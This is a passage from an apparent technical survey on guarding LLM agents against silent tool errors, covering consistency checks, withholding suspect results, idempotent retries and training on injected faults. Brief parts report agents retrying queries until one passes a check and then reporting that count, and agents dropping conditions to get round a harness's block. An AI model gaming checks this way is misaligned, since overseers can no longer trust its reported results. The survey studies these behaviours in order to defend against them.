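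If the service ignores the word "not", the agent's count of 30 is correct, and the identity fails only because the service returned a wrong result for the harness's own query. A failed identity therefore shows that the service answered at least one of the three queries incorrectly, but not which one.

### Records with missing values

The identity assumes that every record either meets a condition or fails it, but in many databases a field can be blank. Suppose 6 of the 120 human samples have no tissue recorded. Under the usual rules of SQL, the standard database language, a blank matches neither "liver" nor "not liver", so a correct database returns 30 liver samples and 84 non-liver samples. These add up to 114 instead of 120, and the check raises a false alarm.

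Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, avoid this by splitting a query into three, which return the rows where a condition is true, false, or unknown because of a blank. Together they must return the same rows as the query without the condition, here 30 + 84 + 6 = 120. Rigger and Su found 175 bugs in widely used database systems, including 77 that produced a wrong result rather than an error or a crash.

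SilentGuard uses only the two-part version, which Dip and colleagues list as a limitation. The identity held on all 25 queries they tried on live services, but the sample is small. Before using the identity, a developer should find out which fields can be blank and how the service treats them.

### Lists, pages and parameters

SilentGuard can also swap a filter's value. If `tissue=liver` returns 120 samples, the harness then queries `tissue=kidney`, and an identical count suggests that the service ignores the filter. The swap works in some cases where removing the filter, the test that Li and colleagues used, is inconclusive. If every record in a catalogue is in English, removing `language=en` leaves the count unchanged even when the filter works, but changing it to `language=fr` should reduce the count to zero. However, two values can have the same count by coincidence, particularly when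 the counts are small.

When a tool returns a list, the harness can check that each record meets the filter, that no record appears twice, and that the number of records matches the total the tool reports. These checks would catch a kidney sample in a list of liver samples, but checking the returned records can't reveal a matching record that the service left out.

Services often deliver long lists in pages. No record should appear on two pages. An overlap suggests the order changed between requests, so other records may have been skipped. Dip and colleagues list this check, along with checks on sorting and on date or number ranges, but haven't tested them. Segura and colleagues found that 2% of their YouTube test cases contained duplicates even in fairly short results. YouTube never promised in its documentation that each video would appear only once, so a repeated record there doesn't prove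 a fault.

The easiest check needs no extra query. Many services publish the parameters they accept, so the harness can reject any request that uses a different one. If an agent sends `organ=liver` to a service that accepts only `tissue`, the harness returns an error listing the permitted names. This check does not catch a wrong value sent under a correct parameter name.

Dip and colleagues read the documentation of 13 public services to see how widely the checks apply. Of 84 operations, 61 allowed at least one relation between results. These included all 43 searches and lists but only 5 of the 16 operations that fetch a single record by its identifier. A stock lookup is of that last kind, so most of these checks would not help the shop's agent with `get_stock`. Every operation had a published parameter list, but these are well-documented services, and a company's internal tools would probably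 do worse.

### Fifteen public research services

Dip and colleagues tested how often real services ignore part of a request, using 15 that researchers rely on, including databases of genes, proteins, species and scientific papers. They sent each one a search without a filter, the same search with the documented filter, and two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. For example, the gene database at NCBI, a US government centre, expects `human[orgn]` inside the search text, but they sent `organism=human` as a separate parameter. They also misspelled the value of a valid filter and asked for more records per page than the service allows.

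| Mistake in the request | Services that failed silently |
|---|---|
| Wrong filter name | 10 of 15 |
| Typo in a filter's value | 3 of 14 |
| Too many records per page | 6 of 14 |
| At least one of these | 11 of 15 |

When given a wrong filter name, the 10 services reported success and returned the unfiltered count. ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules, returned 2,921,148 records, about 691 times as many as the 4,225 the documented filter gives. iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, had the smallest error, returning 18,185 instead of 11,212. An agent might question the ChEMBL figure but has little reason to question the iNaturalist one.

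The value swap caught 26 of the 28 wrong filter names that services ignored. The researchers also tried five typos on each of the three services that ignored misspelled values, and either the swap or the count identity caught all 15. Neither check flagged a problem when they repeated the searches with the correct spelling.

The figure of 11 depends on what counts as a failure. When a value contained a typo, five services searched for the misspelled value and usually found nothing. Dip and colleagues count this as correct, but it would be a silent empty result by Li and colleagues' standard. The survey also doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes. With correct documentation, the agents tested on nine of the services were right 92.1% of the time.

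The researchers then gave agents documentation with one filter name slightly wrong, as it might be if it were out of date. They ran seven models with downloadable weights on five counting tasks per service. Whenever a check failed, the harness rejected the request or withheld the count:

| Check | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Value swap | 17.8% | 25.7% | 55.2% |
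| Parameter list | 21.0% | 70.8% | 7.0% |

Both checks prevented most wrong answers, but only the parameter list led agents to many right ones, probably because agents could see from the rejection which names to use. The value swap showed agents that their counts were unreliable, but not how to fix their queries.

The parameter list worked best on services where each filter is a separate parameter. Some services instead take one search string with the filters written inside it, and a harness can't check those filters against a list of parameter names. With all of SilentGuard's checks on, agents were still wrong in 29 to 57% of runs on four such services, compared with 0 to 6% on the other five.

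The parameter check didn't help when the documentation gave the wrong date format. iNaturalist silently ignores dates written as day/month/year, and agents were wrong in 100% of runs with the check and 97.1% without it. With the full set of checks, the share of wrong answers fell to 20.0%, almost entirely because agents instead answered that the count couldn't be determined.

### Faults that pass the check

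The liver tumour example passes the identity because the service applies the same wrong definition in every query. It counts 36 samples as "liver" and the other 84 as "not liver", which add up to 120. The identity tests whether the parts add up to the total, not whether the service classified the samples correctly. A fault that doubles every count also passes, since 60 + 180 = 240.

To see how their checks handled faults they hadn't designed for, Dip and colleagues froze the method and then wrote six new ones. They ran 36 counting tasks with each, using the harness alone:

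| New fault | Check failed | Wrong answers without checks | Wrong answers left | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text filter also matches related words | 0 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| "Not" leaves out blank fields | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Part of the database doesn't respond | 36 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Records with several tags count more than once | 15 | 36 | 21 | 0 |
| Paging skips records that tie in the sort order | 36 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
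| The search index has lost some records | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All six | 122 of 216 | 132 | 53 | 43 |

All 53 remaining wrong answers came from the related-words and multiple-tags faults, in runs where the identity still held. The blank-field fault caused no errors, presumably because the records involved had no blanks. The check also withheld 43 answers in which the agent's count was right, because the service had returned a wrong result for one of the harness's extra queries.

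Segura and colleagues had the same difficulty with planted bugs. They made 317 faulty versions of four small services written by students, and their relations caught 302. Eight of the 15 they missed changed every output in the same way. The other seven always returned nothing or everything. A service that always returns an empty list satisfies most relations, because an empty list is a subset of itself, but an ordinary test with a known answer would expose it immediately.

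Dip and colleagues also built a deceptive service that inflates every filtered count and adjusts the others so that the identity still holds. Checking every condition caught only 2.8% of its answers. The harness would need a source outside the service to detect the rest.

A relation also can't show that the agent asked the right question. The researchers tested whether the count identity would have caught 60 wrong answers that agents had given on the public services despite SilentGuard. It would have caught 8. In 14 cases the agent had dropped one of the two conditions. In the other 38 it had written a different query, for example using plain words where the service expected a named field, and the service answered that query consistently.

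### Totals that change between queries

The count identity compares answers given at slightly different times, so it can fail even when every answer is correct. If someone adds a human liver sample after the first query, for example, the harness might receive 30, 90 and 121. The value swap can wrongly pass if a service ignores the filter but its total happens to change between the two queries, for example from 18,185 to 18,186. Four of the seven wrong answers that SilentGuard let through in the iNaturalist date experiment passed this way.

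Repeating the comparison helps separate persistent faults from chance changes, which are unlikely to recur. Segura and colleagues recorded a violation only if it appeared again when they reran the test, and SilentGuard checks a failed result once more before acting on it. The harness could also allow for normal variation, as Li and colleagues did, but a wide tolerance would hide small faults, such as a service adding 1 to every count.

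Some services only estimate their totals. One YouTube search reported 3,899 results but returned 16, and in 26.8% of test cases the reported total differed from the number of items returned. YouTube's developers responded by changing the documentation to say that the total is approximate. A service like this can work as documented and still fail the count identity, so the identity isn't an exact check for it.

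### The cost of extra queries

Dip and colleagues measured cheaper versions of the count check on the faults they had designed it for. These figures are for the harness alone, without a model:

| Conditions tested | Extra queries, correct result | Extra queries, faulty result | Faults caught | Wrong counts let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | 80.6% |
| Only the last | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88.0% | 8.8% |
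| One at random | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88.4% | 8.6% |
| All | 5.2 | 5.2 | 97.2% | 0% |
| All, stopping at the first failure | 5.2 | 2.3 | 97.2% | 0% |

Testing a single condition takes two extra queries and gives most of the benefit. Stopping at the first failure saves queries only when there is a fault, so with a tool that usually works the average number of queries stays close to 5.2.

With the full check, a run with a fault took 18.9 seconds on average, compared with 9.2 without the check. The extra queries don't use a language model, so the check was still faster than having a second model judge each result, which took 47.2 seconds. On paid services or those with daily limits, the number of calls may matter more than the time. Segura and colleagues had to save Spotify's and YouTube's responses and analyse them afterwards, because both services limit how many calls a user can make.

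### Reading back after a change

Extra queries are safe as long as they only read data. Chen and colleagues warned in 1998 that follow-up tests on a live system should not modify its database. When the agent itself changes something, the harness can compare the state before and after. If no boxes of coffee filters are on order and the agent orders 24, the list of open orders should then show 24 boxes of CF-100, and orders for other products should be unchanged.

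Reading back is necessary because the tool's confirmation can be wrong, as in the airline tests described earlier. YouTube's embedding fault was a similar case with a real service. The upload succeeded, but the service did not apply one of the user's choices.

A read-back can also give a wrong result if it comes too soon. Many services keep several copies of their data, and a new order may take a few seconds to reach all of them. If the harness reads an old copy, it won't find the order and may place another. Segura and colleagues dealt with this on YouTube by waiting until the service marked a video as processed.

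### When the agent doesn't know whether an action happened

An agent may send an order and get a timeout. The supplier may never have received the order, or may have accepted it and failed to reply in time. If the agent repeats the order, the shop may get a double order of 48 boxes, and if it doesn't, the shop may get none.

Automatically repeating every call is therefore dangerous. Dip and colleagues sent each call twice on ToolMaze, the benchmark of multi-step tasks. On faults that cleared after one call, task success was 60.4%, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But repeating calls also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard.

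Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a wrapper that checks before it repeats an action:

1. It sends the action.
2. If the tool confirms success or reports a definite failure, the wrapper passes that on.
3. If the outcome is unclear, it waits briefly and then reads the current state.
4. If the change is there, it reports success.
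5. If the change is missing, it repeats the action.
6. If the state is inconclusive, it waits and reads again, up to a limit.

The check in step 3 has to cover the whole change. For an invoice, that includes whether the amount is correct as well as whether the row exists.

The researchers tested the wrapper in a simulator with two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. They compared it with an agent that repeated failed calls without checking, and ran each combination 25 times. These are the percentages of runs in which an action took effect more than once:

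| Fault level | Customer, no check | Customer, wrapper | Invoice, no check | Invoice, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0% | 32% | 0% |
| Medium | 44% | 16% | 52% | 16% |
| High | 72% | 20% | 76% | 20% |

The improvement is partly due to a weak comparison, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without looking. In a separate run on the customer task, a version that checked but never repeated an action completed about 80% of tasks, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for the agent without checks. Checking therefore seems to matter more than retrying, although one small test can't show whether retrying did harm.

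The wrapper reads the state only when the outcome is unclear. In the airline example, the tool confirmed an update that had failed, and the wrapper would have passed on that confirmation. To catch such silent errors, the harness has to read the state back after every important change, including those the tool reports as successful.

### Making a repeated action harmless

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting an order to 24 boxes is idempotent, but adding 24 boxes to it is not. A service can make other operations safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to each intended action. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service doesn't repeat the action.

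The key has to identify the intended action. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate it from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a time window. If the shop deliberately placed two identical orders within one window, they would get the same key, and the supplier would ignore the second. If the agent itself retried an order after the window had passed, the key would be different and the supplier would accept a duplicate. Giving each intended action its own identifier avoids both problems.

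*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) studies what happens when a program crashes or loses a reply in the middle of an action. Xu recorded 96 model responses that proposed actions, such as updating a support ticket, and replayed them through several versions of the surrounding software. The full version kept a lasting record of each action, used idempotency keys, and checked the target service after a crash to find out what had happened, a step called reconciliation. Three simpler versions kept no lasting record of which actions they had carried out.

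| Version | Actions that took effect more than once | Outcomes left uncertain after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Each simpler version | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full, without reconciliation | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |
| Full | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |

Without reconciliation, the software never duplicated an action, but after a crash it also never found out whether the action had happened. For the shop, this means a key prevents a double order, but someone still has to check the supplier's records to know whether the filters are coming.

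Xu also tested lost and delayed replies, and in those tests the simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update. They never repeated a change to a case's state, because the service made the change only if the case was still in its original state and so refused the second request. A developer can build the same protection into a stock tool by making it accept an order only if the number of boxes already on order matches the figure the agent last read.

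These safeguards slowed the software to about one-seventh of its original speed. On the Windows computer, the median action took about 91 milliseconds longer, which matters little to an agent that waits seconds for each model reply. Xu tested only 24 cases on single computers and also wrote the service that received the actions, so the test shows how the mechanisms behave but not how reliable they would be with outside suppliers.

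Another approach, described in *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026), is to use software that delays an agent's actions until it is safe to carry them out. If an action can't wait and the task is later abandoned, the software takes a compensating step, such as cancelling an order. This works only for actions that can be delayed or undone, which excludes a message that a customer has already read.

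## Who decides what happens after a check fails

When a tool's result fails a check, the harness can pass it to the agent, with or without a warning, and let the agent decide what to do, or it can withhold the result. In experiments with believable wrong counts, most agents reported the count even after a warning, and only withholding it worked for every model. Warnings helped more when they named another tool that could do the same step. In one set of trials, such warnings more than doubled the number of tasks agents completed.

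### Six responses to a failed check

Suppose `get_stock` returns 12 boxes of coffee filters, but the delivery and sales records imply 26, so the count fails the harness's check. The harness can respond in six ways:

| Response | What the agent receives | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 12 | The agent, unaware of the problem |
| Warn | 12 and a note that the count failed a check | The agent |
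| Warn and name other tools | 12, the note and a list of tools that could supply the count | The agent |
| Warn and allow abstaining | 12, the note and permission to answer that the count can't be determined | The agent |
| Withhold | The note without the 12 | The harness |
| Repair | 26, which the harness worked out from the records | The harness |

An agent can abstain and still tell the user something useful. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, accepts an answer that labels the parts the agent couldn't verify or clearly reports a disagreement between sources. It rejects an answer that hides a tool failure and presents the result as complete.

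### Reporting a number despite a warning

Dip and colleagues compared all six responses on AgentOrchBench, a benchmark built around their catalogue service, which returns only a count. Each of its 36 tasks asks how many of 400 synthetic records meet two or three conditions. The injected faults, such as an ignored filter, repeat on every call, and the count identity can detect all of them.

Seven models with downloadable weights attempted each task twice under each of six faults and twice without a fault. The table shows the average outcomes in percent, with the last column for the runs without a fault:

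| Response | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" | Correct, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 74.0 | 16.4 | 9.6 | 84.9 |
| Warn | 70.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 | 86.3 |
| Warn and name other tools | 37.2 | 9.8 | 52.9 | 82.5 |
| Warn and allow abstaining | 18.2 | 5.0 | 76.8 | 83.5 |
| Withhold | 1.7 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 84.9 |
| Repair | 3.0 | 57.3 | 39.7 | 83.3 |

Some agents were right despite the fault because a fault doesn't change every count.

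A plain warning hardly reduced the number of wrong answers, although the agents had noticed it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The grader counted those answers as wrong because they still gave a wrong number. A person reading one might see the warning and doubt the number, but a program that reads only the number would not.

Telling agents they could abstain greatly reduced the share of wrong answers after a warning, to 18.2% on average, though it ranged from 0% to 59% between models. Dip and colleagues argue that training and scoring reward models for guessing, so a model gives a number unless told that "unknown" is an acceptable answer. Without a warning, 73.3% of answers were wrong even when the prompt allowed abstaining and urged caution, because the agents had no sign of which counts to doubt.

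### A judge with and without evidence

The researchers also tested a second model as a judge of each count. In some runs it saw the results of the harness's extra queries, and in others only the request and the response. The harness either passed the judge's verdict to the agent as advice or blocked the counts that the judge called suspect. These are the percentages of wrong answers:

| What the judge saw | Verdict as advice | Suspect counts blocked |
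|---|---|---|
| Request and response only | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Also the extra queries | 71.2 | 6.1 |

Blocking did not help without the extra queries because a wrong count looks just like a right one. With the queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault, but the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs, so only the combination of evidence and blocking worked. The judge also flagged 13.9% of the runs without a fault, none of which the count identity itself would have flagged.

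### How to withhold a number

When a result fails the check, SilentGuard first repeats the call. If the new result fails too, the harness removes the number and tells the agent to query differently or answer that the count can't be determined. If the agent's final answer includes a count that never passed a check, the harness rejects the answer up to twice, then itself reports that the count can't be determined.

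An agent could get around this by dropping a condition. If it can't get a verified count of human liver samples, it might count all human samples and report that. The harness therefore accepts a count only if the query that produced it had at least as many conditions as any other query in the run.

Hiding the failed count also matters. In a variant that ran the same check but left that count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong, and the rate reached 24.8% for one model. In 130 of the variant's 266 wrong answers, the agent had kept trying new queries until one passed, then reported that query's count.

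### Three frontier models

Dip and colleagues later added three versions of GPT-5.6. In each pair of percentages below, the first is the share of wrong answers with a fault and the second is the share of correct answers without one:

| Response | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 89.4 / 98.6 | 62.3 / 93.1 | 59.0 / 84.7 |
| Warn | 11.3 / 77.8 | 53.9 / 68.1 | 63.2 / 69.4 |
| Warn and allow abstaining | 2.3 / 86.1 | 35.9 / 76.4 | 45.1 / 73.6 |
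| Tell the agent to run the check | 2.5 / 29.2 | 3.9 / 15.3 | 6.9 / 16.7 |
| Withhold | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.2 / 98.6 | 1.4 / 95.8 |

Warnings worked for Sol, which had been the most likely to report a wrong count without them. They helped Terra only a little, and Luna did slightly worse with them. When told to run the check themselves, all three models almost stopped giving wrong answers. But they answered few of the fault-free tasks correctly, probably because they refused most of them.

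The warnings also lowered accuracy on fault-free tasks by 15 to 25 percentage points. This drop is hard to explain, since the count identity can't fail when the service works correctly, and the seven open models showed no such drop. These runs took place on a company's internal platform, and company policy prevents release of the logs. All three models come from one developer, so other frontier models may respond differently.

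### Automatic repair

The repair version of the harness recounts the records by other routes and shows a new count only if one of the routes passes its own check. On the faults it was designed for, it produced far more correct answers than withholding did (57.3% against 2.4%) and only slightly more wrong ones. The comparison was less favourable on the six new faults described earlier, which the researchers tested on the harness alone. These are the outcomes of the 216 tasks:

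| Response | Wrong | Correct | "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| Withhold | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |

Of the 102 wrong answers after repair, 53 came from faults that the check couldn't detect, and withholding also let these answers through. The repair caused the other 49, which the harness had marked as verified. When part of the database didn't respond, the original counts were wrong in 20 of 36 tasks and the repaired counts in 34, presumably because the extra queries also missed records.

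About 56% of the answers each method gave were wrong, but repair answered almost twice as many tasks. The argument against repair therefore depends on the false "verified" label, which gives users a reason to stop checking.

Babu and Agrawal report better results from a system that first diagnoses the failure and then chooses a remedy. For example, it retries after a timeout but fetches new evidence if what it has is out of date. On 100 tasks with simulated tools, it succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for a system that only retried. Its advantage was larger when each system had only one attempt at recovery (94.0% against 85.3%). With a verifier, it let no silent errors through. The system handles only the kinds of failure for which its developers prepared a remedy. Repair looks much better on expected faults in both studies, but only Dip and colleagues tested unexpected ones.

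### Warnings that name another tool

*Outcome Monitors* tested giving the agent advice on tasks where it could often get the answer another way. A detector learns rules from clean runs. When a result breaks one of these rules, the agent still receives the result, with a notice that names the rule and lists tools that could do the same step. The agent can ignore the notice.

The researchers tested the notices on 80 ToolMaze workflows with silent errors, using two DeepSeek and two Qwen models. The notices raised the number of completed runs from 35 of 320 (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%), with 62 runs succeeding only with the notices and 7 only without them. A fifth model, MiniMax M3, completed 20 of 80 workflows with the notices, up from 5. After a notice, agents switched to a listed tool in 48.6% of cases, called some other tool in 33.5%, and repeated the same call in 14.0%.

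ToolMaze's standard prompt already tells agents to consider whether results make sense, so the notices added something that this general instruction hadn't. Giving the DeepSeek models more room to reason didn't replace the notices. In a separate comparison, having a second model review each tool call before it ran raised completions from 29 to 35 of 160 and increased the cost about sixfold, while the notices raised completions to 53 and increased the cost by 7%.

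### The list of tools did the work

To find out which part of the notice helped, the researchers attached a notice to every tool result, right or wrong. They ran 57 workflows with each of the two DeepSeek models:

| Notice | Completed, of 114 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| "This result may be unreliable", with advice to verify it | 30 |
| The same, with a list of tools | 43 |

The caution alone had no measurable effect, and the list added 13 completions. In a related experiment, naming the exact rule the result broke did no better than a general caution when both came with the list (40 and 43 of 114). Timing didn't seem to matter either. Agents completed 33 workflows when the notice came with the suspect result and 32 when the harness attached it to a later, normal result.

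These results suggest that the notice works mainly by reminding the agent of another route, not by telling it which value to distrust. But the samples are small. The researchers calculate that they could reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more, so they may have missed a smaller benefit from precise explanations.

### No gain where agents already succeeded

The notices helped most on tasks that agents usually failed because of the fault. In simulated customer service for a shop, a false order status left DeepSeek V4 Flash with 6 of 50 tasks completed, and the notices raised this to 20. A fault that made payments disagree with prices did less damage. The model completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without notices, as nine tasks improved and nine got worse. In AppWorld, a set of everyday apps for testing agents, the model completed 25 of 32 tasks either way.

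The notices also didn't change how many tasks agents completed when the faults were copied from real incidents. Without notices, agents completed about two-thirds of those tasks. But a completed task can still contain a false value. The researchers could trace the injected value in 122 of the runs without notices. It had spread to a later call or the final answer in 27 of them, and 17 of those 27 still counted as completed.

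### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Warnings left most answers wrong in one study but more than doubled completed tasks in the other. The difference comes more from the tests than from the methods. Dip and colleagues ran the same method, Outcome Monitors, on both benchmarks. On their counting tasks, it left 72.2% of answers wrong, about the same as no guard. Of the ToolMaze tasks with silent errors, it completed 30.5%, compared with 23.2% for a checklist prompt.

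Many of ToolMaze's errors, such as a negative price, are visible once someone points them out, and a detector can recognise them from past results. But a wrong count, such as 120 instead of 30, looks normal. The learned rules flagged 3.5% of the runs with a wrong count, less than the 6.2% of fault-free runs they flagged by mistake.

ToolMaze also often has a working substitute for a broken tool, whereas every query in the counting tasks goes to the same faulty service. Naming other tools in the counting tasks cut wrong answers from 70.1% to 37.2%, but it also cut correct answers from 14.1% to 9.8%. The agents mostly responded by abstaining, because the other tools gave them no way to recover the right count.

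Finally, the studies measured different things. An agent that says it can't determine the count avoids a wrong answer but hasn't completed the task. If a study measures only completed tasks, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer.

### Does the decision have to leave the model?

Dip and colleagues conclude that the harness should make the final decision about results that fail an exact check. Some of the claims they base this on are better supported than others.

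One is that agents don't spot these errors unaided. The evidence for this is strong where the wrong count is believable and every query repeats the fault, but weaker where later results can correct the error. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* took successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, replaced one important tool output with a false one, and let the agent continue with accurate tools. In 87.5% of the judged runs, the agent still reached the right answer, usually without mentioning the problem. These agents had already answered each question correctly once and had accurate evidence afterwards, whereas an agent whose only stock tool keeps returning 12 has neither advantage.

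Most models ignored evidence when they got it, but Sol gave wrong answers in only 2.3% of runs when it had a warning and permission to abstain. A model may therefore be able to decide what to do after a failed check, but a developer can't assume it will, since Terra and Luna came from the same developer and behaved differently. A developer who always uses one model could test it, but would have to repeat the test after every update.

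The harness, the software around the model, already affects what an agent does after a failure. In one of the three agent frameworks that Iannillo and colleagues tested with the same models, the agents called a different tool after 68% of failed calls and finished without another call after 11%. In the other two, they finished without another call after 44% and 49%.

### What withholding costs

Most of SilentGuard's success consists of saying that it doesn't know. Under a fault, it gave no count in 95.8% of runs, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of the lost answers were right because a failed identity can come from the harness's own extra queries. Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Dip and colleagues score each method as

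correct − λ × wrong

where λ is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a correct one. Withholding scores higher than doing nothing when λ exceeds the loss of correct answers divided by the fall in wrong ones. For the counting tasks, this is (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7), or about 0.2, so withholding pays even if a wrong answer does only a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good.

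The threshold was higher when agents had to list the matching records instead of counting them. On new types of fault, withholding cut wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but also cut correct ones from 56.7% to 7.1%. This puts the threshold at about 1.9, meaning that withholding is worthwhile only if a wrong list does more than about 1.9 times as much harm as a correct list does good. For a shop where a wrong list only sends someone to the wrong cupboard, it might be better to show the list anyway.

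False alarms are another cost, and they are why SilentGuard only warns when a check isn't exact. It estimates the false-alarm rate of a learned rule as

1 / (*n* + 2)

where *n* is the number of clean examples on which the rule held. It withholds a value only if the estimate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 examples. No rule on ToolMaze had more than 52, so the harness never withheld anything there. In a test on 80 other workflows, withholding on learned rules gave 32.1% success, against 33.5% for warnings, a small difference. Even with warnings, SilentGuard completed 4.6 percentage points fewer fault-free tasks than Outcome Monitors did.

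### When retrying works better

If a fault is temporary, the harness may be able to get the right value by asking again. Dip and colleagues tested this by sending every call twice and giving the agent only the second result. These are the percentages of ToolMaze tasks that agents completed:

| Duration of the fault | No repeat | Every call sent twice | SilentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 39.9 | 60.4 | 47.6 |
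| Two calls | 32.5 | 56.0 | 46.4 |
| Every call | 25.6 | 27.0 | 24.4 |

Repeating every call did best in each case, although the researchers had predicted the opposite for lasting faults. This works for one-call faults because it doesn't depend on detecting them, whereas SilentGuard repeats a call only after a check fails. But repeating every call made almost no difference when the fault lasted, and on the counting tasks it left 74.4% of answers wrong. It also repeated bookings and payments.

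A harness can avoid duplicates by repeating only calls that change nothing. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, used a rule that retries only queries on a short list, after a connection or input/output error, with at most three attempts in total. The rule acted in all 102 runs with a temporary outage of the agent's workspace and in none of the runs where the test files were unreadable. The rule needs an error message, so it wouldn't respond to a silent error unless the harness also triggered it when a check failed.

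AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends setting retry rules separately for each tool. It also suggests keeping the order in which to try substitute tools in a shared registry instead of in each agent's code. That advice concerns explicit errors, but the same registry could supply the list of tools for a warning like those in Outcome Monitors.

### How the fault rate changes the choice

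Dip and colleagues combined their results with and without faults to estimate what would happen if only some questions met a fault. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of questions that get an answer and the second is the percentage of those answers that are wrong. The 25% row comes from their paper, and the other rows apply the same calculation to the published figures:

| Questions that meet a fault | Say nothing | Withhold | Repair |
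|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 / 6.1 | 86 / 2.7 | 86 / 3.7 |
| 10% | 90 / 13.1 | 79 / 2.9 | 84 / 3.7 |
| 25% | 90 / 24.6 | 67 / 3.3 | 80 / 3.9 |
| 50% | 90 / 43.8 | 46 / 4.5 | 73 / 4.2 |

With a judge that only advised, agents answered 91% of questions at a 25% fault rate and got 24.0% of those answers wrong, almost the same as with no guard. The choice between advising and withholding matters less when faults are rare. At a 1% fault rate, only about one in seven wrong answers comes from a fault, and the rest are mistakes agents make with correct data. Withholding still lowers the error rate at this level, probably because its final check also rejects some of those mistakes.

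The table favours withholding and repair because the count identity can detect all the faults. With undetectable faults, every method's results would move towards those in the first column.

For Outcome Monitors, the question is whether rescued tasks outnumber harmed ones. If *p* is the share of tasks with a fault, *g* the gain on those tasks and *h* the loss on the others, the notices help overall when

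*pg* > (1 − *p*)*h*

The measured gain on tasks with a fault was 17.2 percentage points. The measured loss on fault-free tasks was zero, since agents completed 74 of 114 with and without notices, although five tasks improved and five got worse. These figures imply that the notices help at any fault rate, but both are uncertain. At the least favourable ends of the researchers' 95% ranges, a gain of 11.25 points and a loss of 5.26, the notices help only if at least 32% of tasks have a fault. Few working systems fail that often, so the trials don't yet establish that the notices help in ordinary use.

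### Training agents on injected errors

Developers can train the model to make better decisions instead of adding rules to the harness. In *Retry, Switch, or Abstain?*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on simulated customer-service tasks in which 40% of tool calls could fail. About 65% of the planned failures were explicit errors, and the rest were partial, outdated or false values. Some tasks needed only a retry, some required switching to a substitute for a tool that never worked, and some had no route that worked.

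The researchers also wrote guidance for the prompt, listing substitute tools and rules such as retrying at least once before giving up. These are the percentages of 402 new tasks that the model completed, averaged over five runs:

| Setup | No failures | Failures | Failures, with substitute tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| With guidance | 65.3 | 36.9 | 43.6 |
| With training | 64.5 | 26.4 | 38.8 |
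| With both | 63.9 | 40.8 | 45.5 |

Guidance helped more than training, and most of its benefit came from the list of substitutes and the rules. The prompt also included statistics on how often each tool recovers, but these added little. This fits the finding in Outcome Monitors that agents benefit from knowing which other tools they can use.

Training helped more than guidance on tasks where one tool never worked. The trained model without guidance completed 35.3% of these tasks, compared with 16.8% for the original model with guidance. It also handed fewer of them to a human unnecessarily (57.5% against 74.3%). Guidance raised success on timeouts from 12.4% to 32.5% but lowered it on false values from 33.8% to 29.2%, perhaps because its advice on retrying applies only when the agent knows that something failed. Combining guidance with training raised success on false values to 39.8%.

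The training didn't properly teach the model to abstain, despite the paper's title. It gave the highest reward for completing a task, partial credit for correct steps, and no credit for stopping when no route worked. The test set also left out impossible tasks, and Chen and colleagues say they haven't shown that the model learned when to stop. An agent trained this way might keep trying to get a stock count that no tool can supply.

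Dip and colleagues trained two small models to refuse, using one type of fault and showing the models the harness's check as a warning. On five other types of fault, Phi-4-mini then gave wrong answers 6.7% of the time, down from 73.3%. When the same model was trained to correct the counts instead, it was still wrong 45.3% of the time on those faults. A repair has to suit the particular fault, whereas refusing only requires the model to heed the warning. When the service returned false but consistent data, the check passed and the trained models were wrong every time.

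*PALADIN* (2025) trained agents on injected tool failures paired with examples of recovery, and reports that recovery rates rose by 57 to 66% relative to the untrained models. In any training of this kind, the habits an agent learns depend on the simulator. In the simulator that Chen and colleagues built, a call that returns an error never takes effect, so repeating a failed order is always safe. With a real supplier, the same habit could lead to a duplicate order.
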